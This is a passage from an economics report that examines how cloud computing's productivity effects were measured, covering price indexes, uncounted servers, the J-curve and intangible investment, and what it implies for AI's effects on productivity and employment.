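| Cost of capital | 200 | 170 | 170 |
| Change in TFP | | 0 | +1.7% |

If renting costs as much as owning, value added per worker falls by 5%. TFP does not change, because the firm's lower use of capital accounts for the whole fall. If renting saves €10,000, the firm is more efficient and TFP rises by 1.7% (10/600), but value added per worker still falls by 3.3%.

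TFP is accurate only if the analyst measures both inputs properly. An analyst who compares sales with labour and capital but ignores the cloud bill will find a gain in TFP even when renting saves nothing. One who uses value added but keeps the old servers in the capital stock will find a loss. Sales per worker, which DeStefano and colleagues used, does not change when a firm switches from owning to renting, but it also misses any saving from renting.

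If the cloud provider is in the same country, the lost value added reappears there in the national total. If the provider is abroad, the payment counts as an import, and domestic value added falls. Industry data can therefore understate cloud's effect on the industries that use it. The bias should be largest in services, where Niebel and Schomburg found that cloud replaced hardware. It may partly explain why they found no productivity gain there, though probably only a small part, since computers are a small share of most firms' costs.

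### The price of computing

Statisticians measure the amount of computing that firms rent by dividing spending by a price index. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021) built such indexes in *The Rise of Cloud Computing* from the prices that Amazon Web Services posted online. These prices are hard to interpret because the product keeps improving. If a provider replaces a machine with one twice as fast at the same hourly rate, the price of computing has halved, but the posted price hasn't changed.

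They dealt with this by hedonic regression, which estimates how much customers pay for each feature of a product. For each pair of neighbouring quarters, they fitted an equation of this form:

log(price) = constant + effects of processor power, memory, storage and other features + δ × (second quarter)

The coefficient δ is the price change that remains after allowing for the features. In early 2014, Amazon replaced most of its machine types with much better ones at similar posted prices, which the regression counts as a 28% fall in price in a single quarter. Storage needed no such adjustment, because a terabyte is the same amount of storage in every period.

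| Amazon service | Average yearly price change to end of 2013 | 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | −5.1% | −10.5% |
| Databases | −3.3% | −22.6% |
| Storage | −12.1% | −25.1% |

Prices began to fall faster in the year that Microsoft and Google started to post theirs, and Byrne and colleagues suspect that Amazon was responding to them. The falls were uneven, and in most quarters prices did not change. The published index for computing power falls by 14.5% a year from the end of 2013 to the end of 2016, but by only 5% a year if measured from just after the big cut of early 2014. The researchers had no data on quantities, so a machine type that hardly anyone rented counts as much as a popular one. They also used standard hourly prices, although large customers get discounts.

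The official American price index for hosting services barely moved over the same years. It was 100 in December 2008 and 98.9 in December 2016, according to *Producer Price Index by Commodity* on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Byrne and colleagues' index for computing power fell from 100 in early 2009 to 48.7 at the end of 2016. The official index covers other kinds of hosting and other providers, but its method would have missed much of the fall anyway. When a cloud service changes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) says it assumes that the price moved by the average for similar products. If those products' prices are flat, the index doesn't change when a provider offers better machines at the same rate.

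The official index has not necessarily been wrong by the same amount since then. In 2023 two BLS economists published hedonic estimates for Amazon, Microsoft and Google covering mid-2017 to mid-2019, and found almost no change in quality-adjusted prices. The earlier steep falls may have come mostly from a price war that was over by then. Extending cloud's price falls of 2014 to 2016 into a forecast for AI would mean treating three unusual years as normal.

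A wrong price index for cloud services also distorts GDP less than one might expect. If statisticians miss a fall in cloud prices, they underestimate both how much computing providers sold and how much business customers bought. Providers then look less productive than they are and their business customers look more productive than they are, but the two errors cancel in GDP. An error remains in GDP only for sales to final buyers, such as households or foreign customers.

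Even the largest possible error in GDP growth from mismeasured cloud prices is small. A guidance note from the UN Statistics Division cites an official estimate of $108 billion for American cloud output in 2018, or about 0.5% of GDP. If the price index missed price falls of 10% a year and all of that output had gone to final buyers, measured GDP growth would have been too low by 0.05 percentage points a year.

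### Servers that nobody counted

Byrne and colleagues also noticed that investment seemed to be missing from the official figures. Capital spending by the largest American cloud providers rose by 21% a year from 2010 to 2015, to roughly $50 billion, a surge that a Federal Reserve note (2017) compares to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Yet the official figures for investment in IT equipment were weak. This could be partly because providers keep their machines busier than individual firms do, so the economy needs fewer of them.

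The other explanation is that the providers build their own servers. Statisticians record the purchase of a finished server as an investment, but when Google buys chips and circuit boards and assembles the server itself, they may record only purchases of components, which count as inputs used up in the same year. Official tables for 2015 show IT service industries buying $58.6 billion of electronic components and other computer products and producing no finished electronics.

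Byrne and colleagues assumed that the finished servers were worth as much as their parts. Counting these servers would add $58 billion to investment in 2015, or 0.32% of GDP. (A footnote in the same chapter gives the addition to GDP as $117 billion, without explaining the difference.) Investment in IT equipment would have grown about 2 percentage points a year faster from 2007 to 2015, but GDP would have grown only 0.03 points a year faster. The researchers consider their assumption conservative, since a personal computer sells for about four times the value of its electronic parts. Using that ratio would add about 0.12 points a year to GDP growth.

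This problem makes the move to the cloud look worse than it was. When a firm stops buying servers, measured investment falls, and if the servers its cloud provider builds for itself go uncounted, nothing in GDP offsets the drop.

Statistical agencies have since made some changes, but none settles these questions. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, improved its measures of software that firms write for themselves (BEA 2023), but that update did not address servers. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists a new price index for household spending on software and accessories. The new index includes the BLS hosting index. Household spending is final demand, so any error in the hosting index will now carry over into GDP instead of cancelling out. The revisions go back only to 2021, so they do not change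 the figures for the years of the price war.

The BLS had not adopted its hedonic method for the hosting index when it published the tests. International guidance on cross-border cloud services is also unfinished. In a 2023 note for national accountants, Reinsdorf recommended experimenting with collecting data on these services directly from the large providers.

Official figures for computer investment are no longer weak, though they may have missed some of it in 2015. FRED's *Private fixed investment* series for computers and related equipment rose from $149 billion in 2023 to $179 billion in 2024 and $271 billion in 2025. Comparisons of AI investment with cloud investment therefore need care, because part of the difference may be that statisticians now count servers they previously missed.

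### The argument from slow growth

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, wrote *Generative AI at the Crossroads* in their own names. They point out in a footnote that productivity growth has been modest even though machine learning, cloud computing and smartphones are all mature, and conclude that this should temper expectations of another boom. They still expect higher productivity eventually, arguing that generative AI has the marks of a general-purpose technology and may also speed up research.

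The footnote's argument is somewhat persuasive, but only against large effects. Cloud was cheap, useful and widely adopted, and enthusiasts expected a great deal of it, yet national growth stayed modest. Fast adoption of AI is therefore not by itself a reason to forecast a boom. By the formula above, however, cloud should have added only 0.2% to 0.5% a year in Europe, which is consistent with modest growth. The 1% a year implied by the OECD estimates is much harder to reconcile with it.

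The measurement errors described so far are too small to explain the slowdown in American productivity growth. Missing servers and wrong cloud prices together lower measured growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year on the central assumptions, and less than 0.2 on generous ones, while growth slowed by more than a percentage point after the boom that ended in the mid-2000s. Byrne helped write both the chapter on missing servers and the sceptical footnote, and so was almost certainly aware of the problem when writing the footnote. Unmeasured investment in training and reorganisation could be a larger error, and needs its own calculation.

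A better reply is that growth would have been lower without cloud. Gal and colleagues argue that the gains from digital technology were real but too weak to offset whatever else was slowing productivity. Niebel and Schomburg cite an estimate by Byrne and Corrado that IT as a whole contributed 1.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, with cloud's own part hardly detectable. We cannot test this reply with national data, because we cannot observe the same economy without cloud. The evidence has to come from the firm studies, which do support a modest gain. But anyone who accepts this reply for cloud should also accept that other forces could hide AI's gains, and that total growth cannot be predicted from AI's contribution alone.

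The last reply is that cloud's effects are delayed. New technology can disrupt a firm before it helps, and Baily and colleagues themselves describe the adoption of revolutionary technologies as slow. Niebel and Schomburg summarise a British study by Romanko (2021) in which cloud lowered productivity at first, then raised it by 1% with each year of use, so that firms broke even after two to three years. A delay that short cannot explain why a technology launched in 2006 had so little visible effect by 2019, though it matters more if most firms adopted late. Longer delays are possible if firms have to redesign their work, but that claim is hard to test, because a rise in productivity growth now would fit a delayed effect of cloud and an early effect of AI equally well.

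## Accounting for intangible investment and the productivity J-curve

Cloud's effects may have been slow to appear because firms first had to spend time and money on work that official statistics do not count as investment. A firm that moves its sales records to the cloud may also have to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures. It bears these costs before it sees the gains, so measured productivity falls before it rises. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. People now use the same argument to explain modest results from AI, but it should be applied carefully because almost any disappointing figure in the first few years can be explained this way.

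### What national accounts leave out

Intangible capital consists of lasting assets without physical form. National accounts count spending on some of these assets, mainly software and research and development (R&D), as investment, which adds to GDP. They mostly treat spending on staff training, redesigned processes and new management routines as a current expense. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, point out that these assets are often one-off and hard to quantify.

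Recorded intangible capital also excludes software subscriptions. A firm records a permanent software licence as an asset, but an online subscription to the same program as an expense. Moving to the cloud can therefore reduce a firm's recorded intangible capital even if the firm uses more software.

Leaving a redesigned process out of productivity measurements causes two errors at different times. While staff are working on the new process, they produce something valuable that nobody counts as output. Once the process is in use, it helps produce goods, but nobody counts it as an input.

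### A worked example

Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours a year and produce 100 units. For two years they spend 4 of those hours redesigning how they work, and output falls to 96. From the third year, they produce 103 units in 100 hours.

The correction values the redesign at the 4 units of output lost each year. Labour is the firm's only recorded input, so measured TFP equals measured output per hour.

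| Year | Units produced | Redesign work, in units | Measured productivity | Corrected output per hour | Corrected TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 96 | 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 96 | 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 onwards | 103 | 0 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity falls by 4%, then rises by 7.3% in the third year. The staff produce 3% more per hour than at the start, so corrected output per hour ends at 1.03. But TFP compares output with all inputs, which now include the new process. If its services are worth the 3 units it adds, total inputs are 103 and corrected TFP is still 1.00, because the extra output comes from extra capital.

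That last figure depends on how long the new process lasts. The process cost 8 units, so if it becomes obsolete after just under three years, it only recovers its cost. If it lasts indefinitely and the owners require a return of 15%, its services cost 1.2 units a year. Corrected TFP is then 103/101.2, or about 1.018, and more than half of the gain is a real improvement in productivity.

Now suppose the redesign fails and output only returns to 100. The first two years look the same, and the corrected figures still include 8 units of investment, although what the firm built was worthless.

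### The formula

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, extended this reasoning to the whole economy. For one type of capital, such as software, the error in measured growth is:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

- I is the amount of software investment that statisticians record in a year, and z is its price, so zI is recorded spending.
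- Y is measured output.
- λ is the value to a firm of one unit of software once it is installed, including the training and redesign that go with it. The ratio λ/z is called the intangible multiplier.
- g_I is the growth rate of software investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the stock of software capital.

The first two terms multiplied together give hidden investment as a share of output. Hidden investment is uncounted output, so when it grows at the rate g_I, true output growth is higher than measured growth by that share times g_I. The hidden stock is an uncounted input, and its growth at the rate g_K adds that share times g_K to output growth. The share is the same for both effects because hidden output is also income, which must go to capital since wages are already fully counted. Subtracting the second effect from the first gives the formula.

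When firms adopt a new technology, their unmeasured investment in it usually grows faster than their existing stock of that investment, so measured TFP growth is too low. When investment slows while the stock is still growing, measured TFP growth is too high. If both grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms are still making large unmeasured investments.

Hidden investment lowers measured GDP growth only in years when it increases. In an earlier working paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) estimated that hidden investment would need to average $107 billion a year from 2010 to 2017 to explain the whole slowdown in American GDP growth after the financial crisis, which was 0.55 percentage points a year. But a steady $107 billion a year would lower measured growth only in the first year. To lower it by 0.55 points every year, hidden investment would have to rise by about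 $107 billion every year, reaching roughly $800 billion by 2017.

### Research, software and hardware

The working paper gives separate estimates for three types of capital in the United States.

| Type of capital | Intangible multiplier | Corrected TFP level, around the end of 2016 | Measured TFP growth in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | 2 to 3, estimated | Almost the same as measured | About right |
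| Software | 10, assumed | 18.2% above measured | 0.86 points too low |
| Computer hardware | 10, assumed | 4.4% above measured | About 0.2 points too high |

R&D comes with a lot of hidden investment, but firms have increased R&D steadily for decades, so the hidden investment hardly affects measured growth. Software investment has grown quickly since the 1990s and was still in the early part of its J-curve. Hardware investment had slowed and was in the later part of its J-curve, when measured growth is too high.

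In the published version, the combined correction for software and hardware is 15.9% of TFP by the end of 2017. This is less than the working paper's figure for software alone, so the separate estimates are probably too high.

Even the larger correction does not explain why productivity growth was slow in the years when cloud spread. Measured TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017. With all three corrections, it fell from 2.53% to 0.85%. The corrections raise growth in both periods but make the slowdown larger, because hidden investment added more to growth during the earlier boom. This result assumes that the multipliers for software and hardware stayed the same throughout. If each dollar of software needed more reorganisation after 2005 than before, the correction would explain more of the slowdown.

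### Inferring hidden capital from share prices

Nobody records hidden investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from stock market values. Suppose two firms have the same buildings and machines, but one also has $10 million of software and is worth $100 million more. The software itself explains only $10 million of the difference. The other $90 million could be the value of the trained staff and redesigned processes that came with it. The multiplier, or the added market value per dollar of software, would then be 10.

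For R&D, the researchers estimated the multiplier from listed American companies between 1961 and 2017, with a regression of this form:

market value = constant + β₁ × (total assets) + β₂ × (R&D capital) + industry and year effects + error

Here β₂ is the multiplier. The estimate was close to 3 without a separate measure of spending on sales and administration, and about 2 with one.

One weakness of this method is that the theory behind it assumes firms have no power over prices. A dominant online marketplace, for example, owns a great deal of software and is valuable partly because it has few competitors, so the regression would count its expected monopoly profits as hidden capital.

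Investors can also be wrong. The R&D multiplier varied a lot from year to year, along with share prices generally. During a boom in AI shares, an analyst using this method would find large hidden investment in AI and conclude that official statistics understate productivity, even though the only evidence might be investors' optimism.

The software multiplier is particularly uncertain because Brynjolfsson and colleagues lacked the data to estimate it. They based it on a 2002 study, which found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. The standard error was about 4, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about $4 to $20. Measured growth in 2016 could therefore have been too low by 0.3 to 1.8 points.

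A multiplier of 10 also implies that hidden investment is nine times software spending. American firms spent roughly 2% of GDP on software in those years, so hidden investment would have been about 18% of GDP, more than all the investment American businesses recorded.

### The same method in five countries

Bounfour and colleagues applied the method to listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US from 2006 to 2020. They found a large error only in the US, where official TFP growth was too low by up to 1.6 percentage points, mostly because of software. In Germany and the UK, the error from software was below 0.4 points for most of the period. British firms' spending on organisation produced a separate, small J-curve, in which official growth was too low by up to 0.8 points and then too high after 2018.

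The method finds the most hidden capital in the United States. The researchers suggest that American firms create much of the software that others use, and that firms in continental Europe and Japan have been reluctant to pay for reorganisation. But American technology companies also had unusually high share prices in those years, and some have considerable market power, so the two main criticisms of the method apply most strongly to the United States.

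The data are rough, too. Bounfour and colleagues estimated each firm's software mainly from industry averages rather than observing it. When a country's multiplier came out below 1 or was not statistically significant, they generally replaced it with the average for all five countries. They argue that a multiplier below 1 would mean negative hidden investment, which they consider implausible, and they report that using 1 instead does not change their conclusions. Yet a multiplier below 1 is what one would expect if investors thought a technology was worth less than it cost, and the method cannot detect such a technology with either replacement.

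Cloud computing spread widely in Europe, and the corrections for unmeasured intangible investment there are small. Whatever the true US figure, it is therefore difficult to attribute cloud's small visible effect on European statistics to unmeasured investment.

In *Unveiling the J-curve*, a 2025 working paper, Bijnens, Konings and Putseys measured firms' spending on software, R&D, design, training and organisation from records of sales between Belgian businesses rather than from share prices. They found a J-curve at individual firms, and much higher returns on intangible spending than on other inputs. Firms often record intangible spending as purchased inputs, so a consultant's fee for moving to the cloud lowers value added, as does the monthly bill for rented servers.

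### Does cloud show a J-curve?

A firm that rents computing power doesn't have to buy servers, but it still has to pay for the move to the cloud. Staff have to transfer data, rewrite programs and often run the old and new systems together for a while. Firms that rent only email services have little of this work, while those that move their own programs may have a lot.

Some evidence points to an early dip. Romanko's British study found one. Nguyen and Hambur also found one among earlier Australian adopters of cloud or AI, but not among later ones. The four-year learning curve for rented machines also fits a J-curve, though the sums involved are small.

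The later Australian adopters had no dip, although they should have had one if every adopter had to make the same hidden investment. The dip therefore seems to have been specific to a particular period and not a constant effect of adopting the technology.

To test for a J-curve properly, researchers would need to know what each firm spent on migration and redesign, including its own employees' time, and how its output changed before and after. The Australian accounts combine these costs with all other expenses. In the UK, established firms that adopted cloud closed more of their sites, so they reorganised, but the data do not include the cost of reorganising.

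A rough calculation puts an upper limit on the size of cloud's dip. Weighted by employment, cloud adoption in Europe rose by about 3.6 percentage points a year between 2014 and 2025. If each adopter spent 8% of a year's output on redesign, as the firm in the example did, hidden investment would be 3.6% × 8%, or about 0.3% of output a year. The true figure was probably much lower, since most firms bought only simple services. Because adoption rose at a fairly steady pace, hidden investment would have been roughly constant, so it would have lowered the level of measured output slightly without slowing its growth.

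AI could cause a larger dip because it is spreading faster. If the log-odds of adoption rise by 0.5 a year, adoption grows by about 12 percentage points a year in the middle of the S-curve. With the same cost per firm, hidden investment would be about 1% of output a year. If this investment rose from zero to that level over four years, it would lower measured growth by about a quarter of a percentage point in each of those years.

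The formula of Brynjolfsson and colleagues infers hidden investment from recorded purchases, so applying it directly to cloud can be misleading. When a firm stops buying servers and reorganises its work around rented ones, its recorded investment falls. A fixed multiplier then makes its hidden investment appear to fall too, when it is probably rising. This may partly explain why hardware seemed to have reached the later part of its J-curve by 2016. Bounfour and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting some subscription spending as software investment, but they had to apply a ratio from a Japanese survey to all five countries.

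### AI in American factories

More detailed evidence of an early loss comes from AI in American manufacturing. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants. It reports that 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, before modern language models became widely available. Typical uses included checking products with cameras and predicting when equipment would need maintenance.

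A companion paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), combined the survey's answers into an index of how intensively each plant used AI. It then estimated how productivity differed when the index was one standard deviation higher.

| Comparison | Difference in TFP |
|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021, with statistical controls | −1.33% |
| The same firm in 2012 and 2017 | About −2% |
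| Plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, with an instrumental variable | About −44% |

Selection probably hides some of the loss in a simple comparison. Plants that used more AI produced more value added before any controls, but the difference became insignificant once the researchers controlled for size and industry. Once they also controlled for management practices and capital, the plants that used more AI had lower TFP.

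The second comparison removes lasting differences between firms, but it relies on the assumption that almost no manufacturer used AI in 2012. Its similar result makes a small average loss more credible.

The third estimate needs much more caution. Its instrument was whether plant managers omitted "lack of AI expertise" from their list of barriers to using AI. Plants whose managers omitted it used about 8% more AI, which on a standardised index should mean 0.08 of a standard deviation. The calculation therefore multiplies any productivity difference between the two groups of plants by about twelve, so a gap of about 5% would produce the 44% loss. If part of that gap has a cause other than AI use, the estimate is far too large.

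McElheran and colleagues tested for other causes by looking at job shops, which make small custom orders, and at firms with a single plant. In both groups, the expertise did not increase AI use or make a significant difference to productivity. This supports the instrument, but the researchers do not present the estimate as definitive. They say it describes only marginal adopters, about 3% of plants. These plants were less digitised than average and less likely to be at the company's headquarters, so forecasters should not apply the 44% estimate to AI adopters in general.

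### Which plants lost and which recovered

Older plants did worst, with an instrumental estimate of a 68% loss of TFP among those at least 25 years old. These plants also dropped management practices that had worked well for them, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line workers. McElheran and colleagues calculate that dropping these practices would alone lower TFP by 32%, and conclude that it explains about half of the loss. But percentage losses this large can't simply be added together, while losses in logarithms can. Measured in logarithms, the dropped practices account for 0.40 of 1.13, or a little over a third of the loss.

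Young firms lost less, and may have gained from the start. The same was true of firms trying to enter new markets, compared with those competing mainly on price. Within large companies, plants that did not use AI seemed to benefit when other plants did, so figures for single plants may overstate the company's overall loss, though this result relies on a similar instrument.

McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to real disruption and not just to measurement. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods and bought more robots, both signs that they were changing how they worked. If a plant gives up output now to build a better process, the J-curve correction rightly counts the lost output as investment. But if the plant also abandons routines that used to work, it destroys intangible capital that nobody had counted. A correction that adds the new investment without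 subtracting this loss would make the plant look better than it was.

The evidence of recovery is weaker than the evidence of the early loss. Among manufacturers still operating in 2021, those that used AI in 2017 had faster growth in sales, employment and output per worker over those four years than the others. At younger plants, AI use that was one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker over the period.

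These comparisons leave out firms that adopted AI and then closed. The researchers also did not know the year in which each firm adopted, so they could not show when losses turned into gains. The 2% loss cannot be subtracted from the 2% gain, because the loss is a change in TFP across all firms and the gain is a change in output per worker at young plants. The results fit a J-curve, but they don't show that the average adopter got its money back.

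The study also found that plants that spent more on cloud services used more AI, while those with more computers of their own did not. If cloud makes AI easier to adopt, part of the return on cloud spending may be arriving only now. Researchers who ignore cloud spending could mistakenly attribute gains from the cloud to AI.

### Digital spending at German firms

Bertschek, Erdsiek and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Productivity Growth in the Age of Digitalisation*, studied smaller German firms using an annual survey covering 2016 to 2021, with 21,821 observations. Firms reported their total spending on digital projects, including cloud services, IT consultants and staff training as well as equipment and software. This total includes much of the spending that national accounts leave out.

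The researchers turned this spending into a stock of digital capital, using the formula:

this year's stock = last year's stock × (1 − 0.315) + this year's spending

The 0.315 means that digital capital loses 31.5% of its value each year. If a firm spends €10,000 on training and software, that investment is worth about €6,850 after one year and €3,200 after three.

Firms with more digital capital had higher sales per full-time worker, and the link was stronger at firms that were already more digital. This pattern is consistent with early spending laying the foundations for later gains, but selection could also produce it. Sales per worker also does not account for the cost of cloud services and consultants, so it cannot show whether the spending paid for itself. The survey recorded only each firm's total digital spending, so the separate effect of cloud remains unknown.

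Researchers could still test for a J-curve with similar data if firms also reported how many hours their staff spent on each project and when it started. They could then check whether output fell during the work and recovered afterwards.

### Telling a J-curve from a technology that does not pay

In the first years, a firm making a good investment and a firm wasting its money have the same productivity figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest judging a new technology by whether investment in it creates significant intangible capital. If it does not, they would not call it a general-purpose technology. But they measure intangible capital using share prices, which reflect what investors expect rather than what firms have achieved.

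A later rise in productivity does not prove that the early spending caused it, because the technology may have improved in the meantime, as AI models have. Comparing early adopters with firms that start later helps separate these two explanations.

| What to compare | Early investment pays off | Technology does not pay | Technology has improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters' output after several years | Higher, by enough to repay the redesign | No higher, or too little to repay it | Higher |
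| Adopters that spent more on redesign with those that spent less | Ahead | Level or behind | Level |
| Firms that adopt later with early adopters in the same year | Behind, because they are still redesigning | No lasting gain for either | Soon level |

More than one explanation can be true, and late adopters may also catch up by copying methods that early adopters paid to develop. Researchers should therefore record where firms got their methods and whether they hired staff from earlier adopters.

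The most useful data would track the same firms from before adoption and record when each division began using the technology. They would include hours spent on training and redesign, payments to consultants and the cost of running two systems at once. Firms that abandon the technology or close need to stay in the data, because leaving them out makes any technology look beneficial in the end. If a company introduces the technology at some sites before others, preferably in random order, the later sites provide a comparison.

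A forecaster who expects a J-curve should also say in advance when it will turn upward. The firm in the example spent 8 units and expected to gain 3 a year from its third year, so it should break even during its fifth. If it gains only 1 unit a year instead, it will not break even until its tenth year, and the new process may be obsolete before then.

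## Estimating the effect on jobs

A firm that has reorganised its work around a new technology may employ fewer people, more people, or the same number in different jobs. Cloud adoption is a weaker guide to AI's effect on jobs than to its effect on productivity, because only one of the firm studies counted employees. There is more evidence on AI itself, but much of it is managers' own estimates.

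### Four ways a technology changes employment

The most direct effect is that the technology takes over tasks, so a firm needs fewer people for the same output. But the technology also lowers costs, and a firm that cuts its prices as a result sells more and may hire. Some of its new customers come from rivals, which then need fewer staff. The technology also creates new work, such as configuring rented servers or checking what a language model has written. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, add an effect within the job, where people who hand over one task may get better at their other tasks, which raises demand for those workers.

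For small changes, a simple formula covers the first three effects:

change in a firm's employment = −a + (ε × s × a)

Here a is the percentage of labour that the firm saves on each unit of output, s is labour's share of the firm's costs, and ε is the percentage by which its sales rise when its price falls by 1%. The formula assumes that the firm passes the whole saving on to customers through lower prices, and it leaves out the cost of the technology.

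Suppose a technology saves a firm 2% of its labour, and wages are half of the firm's costs. Its price falls by 1%. If no other firm has adopted the technology, customers switch from rivals and the firm's sales might rise by 4%, so its employment rises by 2%. If the whole industry adopts it, no firm gains an advantage, and sales rise only because people buy more of the product, perhaps by 1%. Employment then falls by 1% at every firm. A study of the first adopters would correctly find that they hired more people, even though the technology would reduce employment once every firm had it. Multiplying a firm-level job estimate by the adoption rate can therefore predict a rise in employment when the actual effect is a fall.

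### Cloud's effect on IT staff and other workers

Cloud most directly replaced the work of buying, installing and repairing servers. The provider's technicians do this for many customers at once, so it should take fewer people in total. DeStefano and colleagues found that established British adopters roughly halved their IT investment per employee, which suggests that they had fewer machines to look after. But neither this study nor the other firm studies estimated cloud's effect on IT staff.

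Occupational statistics can fill part of this gap. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts network and systems administrators separately from software developers, so an analyst can follow both groups from 2006, when Amazon began renting out servers. But if a firm renames its administrator a cloud engineer, the figures may show one job lost and another created. If the work moves to a cloud provider, the job moves to another industry, so the analyst should use totals for the whole economy. Firms also use far more computing than in 2006, so a steady number of administrators could mean that each server needs much less of their time.

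Even a severe loss of jobs looking after servers would be invisible in national employment figures. Suppose that 1% of all employees do this work, and that cloud computing removes half of those jobs at firms with 30% of the workforce. National employment would fall by 0.15%, spread over more than a decade.

The new work is easier to find because employers advertise it. Australian firms that adopted cloud computing or AI were more likely than similar firms to have advertised for people with those skills. The study of large American companies inferred cloud adoption from demand for cloud skills, so it would miss any adopter that wasn't seeking specialists. Neither study shows whether the new jobs outnumbered the old ones.

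Outside the IT department, employment grew strongly at young British adopters and did not clearly change at established ones, which closed more of their sites. A firm that closes a depot in one town and hires as many people in another keeps the same headcount, but the depot's staff may be out of work. Some of the young firms' growth must also have come from taking business from rivals. There is therefore evidence of job growth at some adopters, but no reliable estimate of cloud's effect on total employment.

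### What American businesses report about AI

The largest source on AI and jobs is a supplement to the Census Bureau's business survey, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. The table combines the paper's results with the answers on tasks and employment that Tabarrok published.

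| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the business use AI in any function? | All businesses | 18% did, or 32% weighted by employment |
| Did employees use AI in their tasks? | All businesses | 23% said yes, or 41% weighted by employment |
| What did AI do to employees' tasks? | Businesses using AI in some function | 44% supplemented a task, 10% took one over, 11% introduced a new one |
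| How did AI affect total employment? | Businesses using AI in some function | 2.3% increased, 2.0% decreased, 95.7% no change |

The abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports job cuts in 2% of firms. This is a share of firms that use AI, not of all firms, because businesses that use no AI skip the employment question in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025). If 2.0% of AI users cut jobs and 18% of businesses use AI, about 0.36% of all businesses, or one in 280, cut jobs because of AI.

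An earlier round of the supplement, in the winter of 2023–24, supports this reading. In that round, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, describes the total of about 5% as a share of firms using AI.

The share of AI users reporting a decrease therefore fell between the two rounds. But the share of businesses using AI rose from about 5% to 18%, so the share of all businesses reporting a decrease rose from about 0.13% to 0.36%. Some of that rise comes from the broader definition of AI use that the Bureau adopted in November 2025. The share of all businesses reporting an increase rose about as much, from 0.14% to 0.41%.

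The near balance between increases and decreases does not mean that AI had no net effect on jobs, because businesses did not say how many jobs they had added or cut. A bank that cut 5,000 jobs and a café that did not replace a waiter would both have reported a decrease. Tabarrok notes that weighting by employment hardly changes the results, but this weights each answer by the size of the firm, not by how many jobs it cut. The questionnaire also skips the employment question for businesses that report no AI in any function but have staff who use it on their own initiative.

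The answers about tasks have a similar problem with denominators. Bonney and colleagues report that 91% of firms use AI to supplement employees' tasks, about twice Tabarrok's 44%. The two figures are consistent if the 91% excludes AI users that reported no effect on tasks. Those firms would then make up about half of all AI users.

AI has taken over employees' tasks at only a tenth of the businesses that use it. Of that tenth, 7.1% said AI had taken over a large number of tasks, up from 2.4% in the survey's first round. They are only about one in 800 American businesses.

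How widely a firm uses AI seems to matter more for jobs than whether it uses AI at all. Among adopters, 57% use AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Firms that use it in more functions, or have invested more in operating it, report job cuts more often and also perform better commercially. Employees' use of AI in their own tasks has no significant link with job cuts once the analysis accounts for the number of functions and the investment.

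These correlations may not be causal, because managers determined to save money might both extend AI and cut staff. But if wider use does cause job cuts, the cuts will exceed the current figures as firms extend AI to more of their work.

Just over 1% of AI adopters have hired anyone with AI skills so far, and 64% have changed nothing about their business to use AI. The survey shows little sign of new AI jobs at firms that use AI, though it would not show jobs at AI developers separately.

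### What executives expect

Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia about AI's effects on their own firms. More than 90% reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on sales per employee. For the next three years, however, they predicted on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%. They therefore expected to use about half of the productivity gain to produce more and half to employ fewer people.

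A 0.7% fall in employment would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. Employees instead predicted that AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

Yotzov and colleagues calculated the 0.7% forecast from executives' answers, counting every "small" effect as 2.5% and every "large" one as 7.5% (June 2026 slides). An average of −0.7% could mean that 28% of firms expect a small cut and the rest expect no change. If those firms actually expected cuts of 1%, the average would be about −0.3%.

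The survey also leaves out firms that do not exist yet, as Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge, and any jobs created when people's incomes rise and they spend more. Cloud computing's clearest job growth was at young firms, so leaving out new firms could make the forecast too pessimistic.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 American financial executives at about the same time. The executives reported that AI had almost no effect on employment in 2025. Their forecasts for 2026, weighted to represent the economy, implied that AI would reduce employment by 0.4%, or about 502,000 jobs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 78,000 to 925,000 jobs, but it does not account for the possibility that executives are bad at predicting AI's effects. The two surveys are not fully independent, because they share a co-author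 and both involve the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

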